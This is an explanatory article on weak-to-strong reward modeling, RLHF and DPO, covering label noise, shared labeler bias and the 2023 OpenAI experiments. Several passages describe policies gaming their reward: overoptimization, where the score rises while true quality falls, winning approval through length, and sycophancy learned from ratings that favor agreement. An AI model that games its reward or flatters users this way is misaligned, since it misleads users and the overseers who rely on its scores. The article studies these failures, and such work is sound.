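# Weak-to-strong reward modeling and preference optimization

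## What is being trained when a weak judge teaches a strong model?

Weak-to-strong reward modeling and preference optimization train a large language model on the judgments of a less capable judge, usually a smaller model. The judge compares or scores answers, and the large model learns either to judge answers itself or to write answers that earn good judgments. Both methods developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the judges are people. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA among the developers that have used it since.

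One reason to study weak judges is that people may have to judge work they cannot fully check. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. A milder version of this problem already exists. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management wanted AI to double their output. The number of code changes per reviewer doubled, automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, so the study is evidence that review became less thorough,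 but not that the code got worse.

The other reason is that human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and providers of large commercial models charge for every judgment. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) uses judges with fewer than half a billion parameters. These judges need a modest amount of human-labeled data once and can then label new answers repeatedly.

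These motives need different tests. A developer who wants to save money can buy some human labels and measure how much worse the small judge does, but a person overseeing a model beyond human ability has no better judgments than their own to compare with. Researchers therefore use a small model in place of the person, on tasks where they have true labels. Burns and colleagues warned that this substitution is imperfect because future models will probably represent human behavior very well, so human mistakes may be easier for them to copy than small models' mistakes are for today's large models.

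### From a recorded preference to a score

A preference comparison records which of two answers to a prompt an annotator judged better. For example, the prompt might be "Why does the moon look bigger near the horizon?" Answer A explains that the effect is an illusion, and that the moon is the same size in photographs whether it is low or high in the sky. Answer B says that the atmosphere magnifies the moon like a lens, which is a common but false belief. The annotator reads both and records that A is better.

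A comparison contains no score, and training needs one. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number, the probability becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B).$$

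Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r$ is the reward. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 4 and 3 give the same probability as rewards of −10 and −11. The model is an approximation because it puts every answer to a prompt on one scale, even where annotators have opposite tastes. But Lambert judges that it often works well in RLHF.

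A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a single number, $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts it so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. In practice that means minimizing, on average over the dataset, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded outcome:

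$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. If the model scores the moon-illusion answer one point above the atmosphere answer, the loss is 0.31. If it scores them the other way round, the loss is 1.31. The pull on the parameters grows with the mistake, too. It is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not happen, here 0.27 in one case and 0.73 in the other.

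This loss does not depend on who made the comparison. If the annotator had mistakenly believed the atmosphere story, the same formula would raise the reward of answer B.

### From a score to a policy

The model that writes the answers is called the policy, $\pi$. RLHF starts from a copy of a model that can already follow instructions, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and looks for the policy that maximizes

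$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. On its own, it would drive the policy toward the highest-scoring answer, whatever that answer looked like. The second term, the KL divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers, and it measures how far the policy has moved from where it began. An answer that the reference model would produce 1% of the time and the policy now produces 10% of the time contributes $\log 10$, or 2.3. The coefficient $\beta$ scales this penalty, so $\beta=0.1$ reduces the reward for that answer by 0.23 points.

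According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and to keep the answers varied. Choosing the penalty's weight, $\beta$, takes judgment. If $\beta$ is too high, the policy barely changes. If it is too low, the policy can drift into exploiting the reward and lose abilities it had before, as *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) notes. Most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty in 2026, according to Lambert.

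The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, and a few lines are enough to find it. For one prompt, both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, so they combine into the average of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

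The denominator is almost a probability distribution over answers, but it does not sum to one. Call its sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it. The quantity to minimize is then the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the rescaled denominator, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy at all. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best policy is the rescaled denominator itself:

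$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescales them to sum to one. Suppose the two moon answers were the only ones possible, the reference model wrote each half the time, and A scored one point higher. With $\beta=1$ the best policy writes A 73% of the time, with $\beta=0.5$ it writes A 88% of the time, and with $\beta=0.1$ it almost never writes B. A small error in the reward can therefore cause a large error in behavior when the penalty is light.

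The formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. But it also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$: how much more likely an answer has become since preference training began, scaled by $\beta$. Putting it into the reward-model loss gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

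$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO trains the policy on comparisons as though the policy were a reward model, without using a separate reward model or sampling new answers. At $\beta=0.1$, doubling the probability of A and halving that of B raises the predicted chance of preferring A only from 50% to about 53%. Reaching 73% requires the odds of A against B to rise by a factor of about 22,000. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities (tokens are the word pieces the model writes one at a time), so spread over 200 tokens, this factor is only about a 5% increase per token.

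Dropping $Z(x)$ does not change how answers to the same prompt rank. Rafailov and colleagues proved that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy. But without $Z(x)$, implicit rewards have no common zero across prompts, so comparing a reward of 2 on one question with a reward of 3 on another gives little evidence of which answer is better.

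### Three places for the weak judge

Papers on weak-to-strong alignment use the small model in three different ways, and results from one do not necessarily apply to the others. The weak supervisor is the less capable model or person that supplies the labels or scores; *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) notes that "weak teacher" and "weak model" mean the same thing. The strong student is the more capable model that trains on those labels or scores.

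In the first arrangement the student becomes a reward model. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, set it out cleanly. They split the training comparisons into two halves and train a small reward model on one half with the true labels. That model then goes through the other half and gives, for each pair, a probability $q$ that one particular answer is the better one. The large reward model trains only on those probabilities, with the loss

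$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is its own Bradley–Terry probability for the same pair. If the small model puts 60% on the atmosphere answer, the loss is lowest when the large model puts 60% on it as well.

Taken literally, the objective trains the student to imitate its supervisor. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student would reproduce its supervisor. Any improvement has to come from what the student already knows from pretraining and from having to generalize from a limited number of labels. A model that can explain optics may learn to prefer the correct explanation more easily than it learns the small model's particular confusions.

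How well this works depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. If a supervisor flips one label in five at random, nothing in the answers predicts the flips. With enough data, the best-fitting student then assigns 80% probability to the better answer in every pair, and so ranks every pair correctly. If the supervisor instead always labels popular myths as the better answer, its errors follow a pattern that a capable student can learn. Real weak models are closer to the second case because their mistakes depend on the example, and Burns and colleagues consider such errors much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

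A reward model is used to train a policy, which may then write answers unlike any in the comparisons. Accuracy on held-out comparisons also cannot reveal the reward model's errors on such answers. The 2023 OpenAI experiments measured reward-model accuracy and left out the reinforcement learning step.

The second arrangement skips the large reward model and makes the student the policy. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, train a small model by DPO on human comparisons, then use its implicit reward to score both answers in each unlabeled pair. They label the higher-scoring answer as preferred and train a larger policy on these labels by DPO. Afzali and colleagues do much the same, but their small judge has an explicit scoring layer and is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

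Since DPO is reward modeling in another form, the student can again depart from its labels where its own knowledge supports a better rule. But more can go wrong. A plain label discards the margin, so a pair of answers that the small model scored almost equally counts as much as a pair it scored far apart. Tao and Li also use the weak judgments twice, first to fine-tune the large model to imitate the answers that the small model chose, which produces the reference model, and then as labels for DPO. The policy also learns from a fixed collection of answers, so if both answers to the moon question are poor, it is only trained to favor one poor answer over the other.

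In the third arrangement, the target is the small model's score itself. Reinforcement learning can train the policy to earn high scores, with the small model scoring each new answer the policy writes. A simpler variant, best-of-$n$, leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The formula for the best policy contains only the weak reward and the reference model, so the large model's knowledge affects the result only through the answers it was already likely to give. If the small model scores the atmosphere answer one point too high, ideal training at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies that answer's relative odds by 22,000, however well the large model understands optics.

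A student that learns from a finite set of weak labels receives no penalty for disagreeing with its supervisor on a new pair outside the training data. If the supervisor instead scores every new answer, each disagreement lowers the student's reward, and further training tends to remove the disagreement. With enough training, the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls overoptimization.

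Zhu and colleagues' method mostly fits the third arrangement. They use the change in a small model's log-probabilities after preference training as the reward. They then train the large policy so that the change in its own log-probabilities matches that reward, up to a scaling factor, on a fixed set of answers. The weak score is the target, but matching it on limited data leaves some room for generalization. A developer can also use the arrangements in sequence, for example by training a large reward model on weak labels and then optimizing a policy against it. Any error the reward model failed to correct then becomes part of the policy's target.

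### Measuring what the student gains

To say whether a student did well, researchers need to know what it could have done with good labels. They train the same large model on ground truth and call the result the strong ceiling. Burns and colleagues then define the performance gap recovered (PGR) as

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

Suppose a small reward model ranks 64% of test pairs correctly, the large model trained on its labels ranks 67%, and the large model trained on true labels ranks 74%. The student gained 3 of a possible 10 points, so the PGR is 0.3. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as the model trained on true labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) still uses this measure, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising a 4-billion-parameter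 one.

PGR is unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, as it often is in preference modeling, where guessing already gets half the pairs right. If the ceiling in the example were 64.2%, the same 3-point gain would give a PGR of 15, or 1,500%. Le and colleagues report values of 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%, which can arise only when the supervisor and the ceiling are almost level. In such cases the accuracies are more informative. Policies have no single accuracy to put into the formula, so experimenters often compare their answers using scores from a larger, separate reward model. This score, called the gold reward, is itself a stand-in for quality. Even the "ground truth" behind a reward model's ceiling is usually a set of human comparisons that includes the annotators' mistakes.

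## Can a reward model judge better than the people who labelled its data?

A reward model can judge better than its labelers if their mistakes are mostly random, because it learns from thousands of labels and random mistakes cancel out. If most labelers make the same mistake, the model cannot correct it from the labels alone. Real preference data contain both kinds of error, along with many disagreements in which nobody is wrong.

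### Random mistakes

Suppose that careful readers prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and that slips of attention reverse each label with probability $e$, whichever answers are on the screen. A label in favor of A is then either a preference for A that survived or a preference for B that flipped:

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

With enough data, the model that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss predicts $p'$, the preference rate in the recorded labels. If the flip rate $e$ is below one half, then $1-2e$ is positive, so flips move $p'$ from the careful readers' rate $p$ toward 50% but never past it. For example, if 90% of careful readers prefer A and 30% of the labels are flipped, the recorded preference for A is 66%, and the fitted difference in reward (the log-odds) is 0.66 instead of 2.20. Because that difference is still positive,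 the reward model always ranks A higher, while a single label favors A only 66% of the time.

Flips do destroy information about margins. At a 30% flip rate, even a unanimous preference shows up as 70%, so no pair's labels can support a reward difference above 0.85. Flips also shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones, so a single reward per answer cannot fit the labels exactly. If A beats B by 2.20 and B beats C by 2.20, the flipped labels put each of those gaps at 0.66, but they put the gap between A and C at 0.82 rather than the 1.33 needed for the gaps to add up. The fitted rewards are therefore a compromise, which keeps the answers in the right order if annotators compare all three pairs equally often.

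The usual remedy for noisy labels is to ask several people and take the majority. If three labelers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3\times 0.7^2\times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

Tripling the labeling cost removes less than a third of the errors, and five labelers reach only 83.7% accuracy. A reward model instead pools labels from different pairs. One annotator may believe the myth about the moon, and another may make a mistake on a question about tides. If most labels on science questions still favor the accurate answer, a model that can recognize accuracy will score the accurate answer higher in both cases. Pooling may be one reason why, as Afzali and colleagues found, a judge with 125 million parameters can sometimes provide more useful training labels than people do.

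Canceling out random mistakes takes a lot of data. When a preference is close to even, randomly flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the signal to 40% of its size and leaves the sampling noise about the same, so establishing which answer is preferred takes about six times as many labels. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, proved a related result about how much reward a user loses by using an imperfect reward model to choose the best answer. If preferences can be arbitrarily close to even, their bound on the loss falls only with the cube root of the model's squared error, so a thousandfold smaller squared error lowers the bound tenfold. If preferences are clear, the bound falls almost in proportion to the squared error, and the same improvement lowers it nearly a thousandfold.

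Annotators are more likely to make mistakes when two answers are close in quality. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, allow for this by assuming only that annotators do no worse than a coin flip and improve as the gap between the answers grows. They argue that a reward model that matches these labels also tends to match the true order. Their formal guarantee is much weaker than that claim. With its main error parameter set to 0.1, it requires annotators to be right about 94% of the time on nearly all pairs, yet guarantees the correct order for fewer than 60% of pairs.

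Random flips can come from annotators who guess. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an annotator who reads carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise guesses. Half of the guesses are correct, so the flip rate is $(1-\eta)/2$, and an annotator who guesses on 60% of pairs has a flip rate of 30%. The paper cites earlier work that found noise above 20% in many preference datasets.

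People also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and picked the same side 68% of the time. If their real preferences had not changed, this corresponds to choosing against them 20% of the time in each session, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. Agreement was 74% where they had first called an answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, which is consistent with close pairs being harder to judge. These figures are rough because there were only 75 comparisons.

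### Flipping labels on purpose

In 2024 Shen, Sharma and Qin, in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested how much random flips matter on real data. They took four public preference datasets, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a chosen share of the training pairs, and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that accuracy hardly changed until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% flipped, the models kept these shares of their full accuracy:

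| Dataset | OPT, 350M | TinyLlama, 1B | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2 Chat, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

These percentages overstate how well the models held up, because they include the accuracy a model would get by guessing. A model that falls from 70% accuracy to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost 7 of its 20 points above chance. The percentages also don't show that any model was more accurate than the labels it trained on. The altered labels still matched the originals 70% of the time, so a model that kept 95% of its accuracy would be more accurate than those labels only if it had started above about 74%.

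Shen and colleagues also flipped labels in datasets that may already have contained mistakes. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, reversing 30% of all labels at random would bring the error rate to 40%. They suspect that HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, had noisier labels to begin with, because models trained on it lost confidence faster as the share of flipped labels grew.

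The models' probabilities moved closer to 50%, as the formula predicts. This made the models trained on UltraFeedback less overconfident and so better calibrated, and the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 0.183 to 0.086. But calibration is a poor measure of judgment here, because a model that answered 50% on every pair would have no calibration error.

Accuracy on fixed pairs of answers can understate how much label noise hurts a reward model that has to choose among many answers. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues simulated annotators by prompting OpenAI's models, flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the training labels, and used the resulting reward models for best-of-$n$. With 0% or 17.5% flipped, the chosen answer kept improving as more were sampled. At 25% and 35%, its quality rose and then fell.

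That fall is probably due to limited data. With around 10,000 comparisons and a weaker signal, the reward model ranks some answers wrongly, and picking the top score out of hundreds favors answers that were mistakenly scored too high. Random errors are therefore harmless only in the limit of plentiful data. Shrinkage cannot explain the fall, because best-of-$n$ uses only the ranking of the answers, which uniform shrinkage does not change.

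### Mistakes that labelers share

Suppose instead that labelers like long answers. Their choices follow $q + b\,\ell$, where $q$ is an answer's quality, $\ell$ is its length and $b$ is how strongly labelers favor length. The loss depends only on their choices, so the best-fitting reward is also $q + b\,\ell$. More data makes the estimate of $b$ more precise but does not bring it closer to zero.

In the moon illusion example, suppose the correct answer A is better by 1 point, but B is longer and more confidently worded, which labelers value at 1.5 points. They then choose B with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%. A majority of three labelers is wrong 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong more than 99% of the time. Averaging corrected the labels when the errors were random, but it makes them worse here because the labelers share a bias.

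An overall error rate below one half is therefore not enough for a reward model to learn the correct preference on every kind of pair. Labelers might be right 90% of the time on three quarters of pairs, but only 10% of the time on the remaining quarter, where a long wrong answer competes with a short correct one. Overall they are right 70% of the time, the same as labelers with 30% random flips. But a reward model trained on their labels can reach at most 75% accuracy, while one trained on the randomly flipped labels can approach 100%.

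Length bias is well documented. In a 2023 study by Dubois and colleagues, crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time and the one containing a list 69% of the time. The rates for simulated annotators were similar, at 64% and 63%. Not all of this preference is a mistake, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

OpenAI's early work on summaries had the same ambiguity. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and found that length explained about a third of RLHF's advantage over ordinary supervised training. When they controlled for length, people still preferred the RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, about 5 points less than without the control. The comparisons alone don't show whether labelers preferred longer summaries for covering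 more or just for being longer. If they preferred length itself, a policy trained on the reward learns to win approval by writing more.

Flattery could enter the reward in the same way. If labelers give higher marks to answers that agree with them, training rewards sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already believe. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence that experts do rate this way. In its survey, 6,749 scientists rated research hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers, without access to the hypotheses in those papers. The more an idea resembled their own, the more feasible and probable the scientists judged it and the more willing they were to adopt it, although they also found it less novel. The ideas were not generated to please the scientists, and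 an expert's own hypothesis may really be more plausible than the alternatives. But a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to favor agreement either way.

Other shared mistakes come from a lack of expertise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of open reward models and how its developers collected preferences for them. It reports that language models were more reliable than human annotators on math and code, because few annotators are experts in every branch of either. Language models guided by human judgments produced labels with higher agreement than either people or language models working alone.

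However, replacing people with a model does not remove shared error, so labels can become more consistent without becoming more correct. In AlpacaFarm, a single GPT-4 annotator had much less random variation than people did, with one label differing from the majority of three others at a rate of 0.1, compared with 0.35 for people. But the majority of four labels from one of the best GPT-4 annotators still differed from the majority of four people on about a third of pairs. Some of that gap is noise in the human majority. The rest is a difference in judgment, which more labels from the same GPT-4 annotator would not remove.

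### When people want different things

The labels discussed so far had a right answer behind them, but labels often do not. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged every pair. Annotators split over which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. On 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively, some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

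The researchers read samples of these pairs and found that most disagreements involved taste or an unclear request. For a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and annotators differed over which they preferred. Differing preferences about detail played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. So even when annotators prefer longer answers overall, many of them may want shorter ones.

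A Bradley–Terry reward model cannot represent a split in users' preferences. Suppose 60% of users want the short answer and 40% want the long one. The fitted reward puts the short answer ahead by 0.41, exactly as it would if everyone wanted the short answer and annotators flipped 40% of their labels. Training a policy on this reward exaggerates the difference. If the reference model writes each answer half the time, the best policy at $\beta=0.1$ writes the short one 98% of the time, so the 40% almost never get the answer they want. Asking the same people twice would help to separate the two cases, because only careless annotators would contradict their own earlier answers. Liu and colleagues similarly recommend repeated labels to check annotators' effort when there is no correct answer to compare with.

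Zhang and colleagues found that reward models gave about as large a gap in reward between two responses when annotators disagreed over which was better as when they agreed. This held even when the models were trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's, which lowered their confidence on all kinds of pairs. When the researchers used a small reward gap to detect disagreement, Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

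Models that predict a spread of possible rewards for each answer did better, at 0.58 to 0.65, and one of these designs matched the ordinary models' accuracy at predicting preferences. Developers can therefore recover some of the information about disagreement, but only if they keep individual labels and train a model that can represent it.

### Better by whose judgment?

Showing that a reward model judges better than its labelers requires a better judgment to compare both with. The most common measure is agreement between people, which is easy to misread. In their 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues found that hired labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other on only 73%, a difference within the margin of error. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023)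 reports more figures from the same project. Researchers' agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% after they discussed the pairs. Taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement from 72% to 77%. The increase after discussion suggests that many of the disagreements were oversights, although people may also defer to one another when they discuss a pair.

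A reward model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, because two noisy labels disagree more often than either disagrees with the truth. Such a result is a sign that the model has averaged out some of the labellers' noise. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) instead treats agreement between people as the practical upper bound. Its experts agreed with one another on 71.4% of comparisons between long research reports, and a model that writes grading criteria reached 65.7%. But all three experts chose the same report in 57.8% of the comparisons, so a model that always picked the majority's choice would match all three labels in those comparisons and two of the three in the rest, or 86% of individual labels.

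The closest recent result comes from Bao and colleagues, who trained 14-billion-parameter reward models on scientists' ratings of ideas and tested them on held-out pairs. The models correctly predicted which idea the scientist had rated higher in 62–69% of pairs, depending on the field and on whether the criterion was novelty, feasibility or probability. Peer reviewers of conference papers agreed with one another 61% of the time. The comparison is suggestive, but the reviewers were judging other people's papers rather than these ideas. A direct test would have individual annotators and a reward model trained on their labels judge the same pairs, and compare both with experts who did none of the labeling.

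A gold reward model costs less than a panel of experts, but it helps only if its errors differ from those of the model under test. If both are right on 70% of pairs, they agree on 58% when their errors are independent, 100% when their errors coincide, and 40% when they never err on the same pair. High agreement may therefore reflect shared mistakes, and a student that stopped favoring long answers would score lower against a gold model that still favored them.

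Public reward models are often not independent of the data used to test them. Zhang and colleagues could test two leading models, from Skywork and NVIDIA, on only one of their two datasets because both models had trained on parts of the other. AlpacaFarm shows how a similar overlap can mislead. The same pool of simulated annotators supplied its training labels and final verdicts, with random flips added only in training. By those verdicts, reinforcement learning raised the policy's win rate against a reference model from 37% to 47%. But when Dubois and colleagues asked people to judge a policy trained on the simulated labels, it won 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the model it had started from.

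A gold model can also be too noisy to be useful. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a public reward model picked the response humans preferred in 71% of math pairs but only 57% of coding pairs, while a proprietary one picked it in 88% and 74%. If we take the 57% at face value and assume independent errors, a perfect student would agree with the public model on 57% of coding pairs, and a student that is right 70% of the time would agree on 53%. A real 30-point difference in accuracy would therefore shrink to a difference of about 4 points in agreement. Good scores on public benchmarks don't rule out this problem. The reward models that Bao and colleagues took from the top of one leaderboard performed close to chance at predicting scientists' ratings.

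Checks against outside experts are harder to arrange, but they can reveal errors that held-out labels miss. In 2023 Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on different selections of 2,000 summary comparisons and compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of other summaries. The model trained on pairs with a broad mix of labeler agreement levels was the most accurate on held-out labels, and its scores followed the experts' relevance ratings most closely (rank correlation 0.74). But its correlation with their ratings of factual consistency with the source text was only 0.35, compared with 0.75 for a model trained on pairs where the labelers had agreed most.

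## Why did reward models gain least in the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments?

Nobody has established why reward models gained least. In December 2023 Burns and colleagues trained large models on small models' labels for three kinds of task. When the large models learned to judge chatbot answers, they recovered only about 10% of the gap between the small models' performance and their own performance when trained on correct labels. On language tasks such as science questions, the largest models often recovered more than half. The paper lists this difference among its open questions. The researchers later suggested that pretrained models may not represent human preferences clearly enough for weak labels to bring them out. One of their experiments supports that suggestion, but it closed only part of the gap, and other explanations remain possible.

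### How the experiment worked

The comparisons came from a mixture of datasets that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each record contains a conversation ending with a user's message, two candidate replies to that message, and a labeler's choice between them. Outsiders cannot examine these data, so most explanations of the result are hard to check.

The researchers started from base models, which OpenAI had pretrained to predict text but had not taught to follow instructions. The models shared GPT-4's general architecture and training data, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The researchers gave each model an output layer that produced a single score, and trained a small model on the human labels for half of the comparisons. They then trained the large model for one pass on the small model's probabilities for the other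 half. They measured how often the large model ranked held-out pairs the way the human labelers had, and did no reinforcement learning afterwards.

Accuracies ran from roughly 60% to 72%, so a PGR of 10% is a small gain. If the supervisor is right on 60% of pairs and the ceiling on 70%, the student is right on 61%. If the student and supervisor disagree on 20% of pairs, that one-point lead means the student is right on 10.5% of all pairs and the supervisor on the other 9.5%. The student is therefore right in 52.5% of the disagreements, only slightly better than chance.

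Students nearly always gained something, but PGR on preferences almost never exceeded 20%, even when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor. On language tasks, PGR rose with the student's size. The research group EleutherAI later found positive PGR on all but four of the language datasets it tried with open models.

Differences in training may explain a small part of the contrast. On language tasks, the researchers stopped training when the student's agreement with weak labels on held-out examples was highest, but they trained the reward models to the end of the data. Judging by the language results, early stopping added about 5 points of PGR, far less than the difference between 10% and 50%.

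### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, well before the student had gone through the data once. A weak supervisor makes the same kinds of mistakes throughout the data, so a student can overfit to the pattern of those mistakes without seeing any example twice. The usual form of overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples, is unlikely when it sees each one only once.

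For example, suppose the supervisor's labels tend to favor confident answers. Early in training, the student may learn mainly to score accurate answers higher, because that fits many of the labels and the student can already distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Later it can fit the remaining labels better by scoring confident answers higher too. It may then start to score the story about the atmosphere above the correct explanation of the moon illusion.

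Experiments on language tasks fit this account. Burns and colleagues added different kinds of errors to true labels, matching a weak model's error rate. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, which is an easy pattern to learn, students overfitted much faster than they did on a real weak model's labels.

To estimate how much overfitting hurt the reward models, the researchers picked the step in each training run with the highest accuracy on human-labeled test pairs. This raised PGR by about 5 points, or half a point of accuracy if the performance gap is 10 points. The method can't be used in practice because it requires true labels, which a weak supervisor cannot provide. The improvement may also be slightly exaggerated, since picking the best of many noisy measurements favors those that are high by chance.

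The same procedure raised PGR on language tasks by about 15 points. Overfitting to weak labels therefore seems to have hurt students less on preferences than on language tasks, although the language students made two passes through their data and so had more time to overfit. Overfitting helps explain why PGR on preferences was low, but not why it was lower than on the other tasks.

Burns and colleagues also tried to discourage copying directly. Their confidence loss replaces the supervisor's probability $q$ with the target

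$$(1-\alpha)\,q+\alpha\,\hat p,$$

where $\hat p$ is the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ grows over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives the correct moon answer a 40% chance of being better and the student favors that answer, the target at $\alpha=0.5$ is 70%. The student now trains toward its own view instead of the supervisor's mistake.

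On language tasks, this raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. But when Burns and colleagues announced the results, they wrote that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data."

They did not explain the failure, but the figures above suggest a reason. The confidence loss strengthens the student's existing predictions, which helps only if those predictions are better than the supervisor's. A student that is right in 52.5% of its disagreements with the supervisor would replace the supervisor's mistakes with nearly as many of its own. Le and colleagues later tested the confidence loss on open models, using twelve combinations of model family and preference dataset. It raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset in six combinations and lowered it in the other six.

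### Smaller steps

Bootstrapping did not improve reward models in preliminary experiments. The method splits a large gap between supervisor and student into smaller steps by having a small model label data for a medium-sized one, which then labels data for a large one. It helped in chess, where students learned much more from supervisors close to their own size. Burns and colleagues found the reward model result unsurprising, because a smaller gap did not give a higher PGR on preferences.

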